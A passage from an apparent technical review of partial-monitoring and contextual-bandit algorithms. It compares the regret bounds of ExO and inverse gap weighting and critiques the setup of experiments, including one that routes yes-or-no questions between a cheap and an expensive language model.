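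Minimising this objective exactly may also be intractable, but simple rules come close enough. In globally observable games, the learner plays the action with the lowest estimated loss most of the time and a random action otherwise. In locally observable games, inverse gap weighting works without modification, because a chain of neighbours leads from any action to the one with the lowest estimated loss, and estimated losses never rise along the chain. Inverse gap weighting gives higher probabilities to actions with lower estimated losses, so the learner plays every action on the chain at least as often as the first and can add up the loss differences between neighbours.

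When the contexts are random, a variant needs only about log T regression fits, but the time each fit takes still depends on the class. For a finite class, the paper's estimation method is a form of exponential weights over the models, which takes time proportional to the number of models unless they have useful structure.

Balagopalan and colleagues compare their method with the original ExO theoretically. ExO handles adversarial outcomes but not contexts, and it must solve an optimisation problem, whereas the new method uses a formula. Their comparison table also lists constructing neighbour chains as a step ExO performs in every round, but in Lattimore and Szepesvári's paper the chains appear only in the proof.

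The table also gives the new method a regret bound that is smaller by a factor of √A in locally observable games, but this leaves out the regret from estimating the model. Without contexts and with d outcomes and S signals, the new bound is of order A·S·√(d·T), up to logarithms, and the ExO bound is of order A^(3/2)·S·√(T·log A). The new bound is lower, roughly, only when there are fewer outcomes than actions.

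### What the experiments tested

Lattimore and Szepesvári tested ExO on the coin game, using a coin with a fixed bias and runs of 2,000 rounds. At a price of 0.3, where the game is locally observable, they compared ExO with an earlier algorithm called Neighbourhood Watch 2. At a price of 1, where the game is only globally observable, they compared it with a 2006 algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz. The solver used the quadratic approximation of the optimisation problem. The paper reports the regret only as curves in a graph.

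Levy and Mansour compared their algorithm with four others based on regression, including SquareCB, and with a supervised baseline. They used 18 small classification datasets from a collection of more than 500. The learner received a loss of 0 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one, and each algorithm ran on ten random orderings of each dataset. Their algorithm and three of the others each came closest to the baseline on four datasets, and SquareCB came closest on two. Levy and Mansour conclude that no algorithm was clearly better than the rest.

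The tested version differs from the one in the theorem. It used an online regression oracle instead of exact least squares, and Levy and Mansour tuned the bonus and the learning rate separately for each dataset. They tried 180 combinations of settings for their own algorithm and 60 for FastCB, one of the rivals, so their algorithm had more chances to get a low loss by luck.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested inverse gap weighting on choosing between a cheap and an expensive language model. They used 12,648 yes-or-no questions, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the cheap model and Llama-2-13B-Chat as the expensive one. For each question, the learner received 138 numbers describing the question and the cheap model's uncertainty and internal state. Using the expensive model cost 1, and a wrong answer from the cheap model carried a penalty between 1.8 and 3.3. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed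 with the expensive model's, even if the expensive model was wrong. A learner that knew the chance of disagreement would use the expensive model whenever that chance exceeded 56% at the lowest penalty or 30% at the highest.

Over 20 random orderings, inverse gap weighting had a lower average cost than CBPSide, an older method based on confidence intervals, at all nine prices. This held with logistic regression and with boosted decision trees. The tree version also beat a Bayesian method. A simple method that explores first, then commits, was competitive, which Balagopalan and colleagues attribute to the small number of questions relative to the 138 features.

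Their other test was a synthetic version of the spam-filter problem, with ten features, 3,000 rounds, 20 repetitions and five different penalties for asking. Inverse gap weighting beat CBPSide and the explore-first method at every penalty, and beat a randomised version of CBPSide at some. The main text describes the data as coming from a logistic model, while the appendix describes a fixed threshold without noise, which is an easier problem. In both tests, they tuned each method's amount of exploration on the same runs they used to report its losses. They call the language-model comparison exploratory.

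None of these experiments used ExO+, or any form of ExO with contexts or a policy class. They also don't test whether regret grows with the logarithm of the class's size. And 10 or 20 runs are too few to check a guarantee for 99% of runs, because a disaster that happens once in a hundred runs would probably not occur in any of them.
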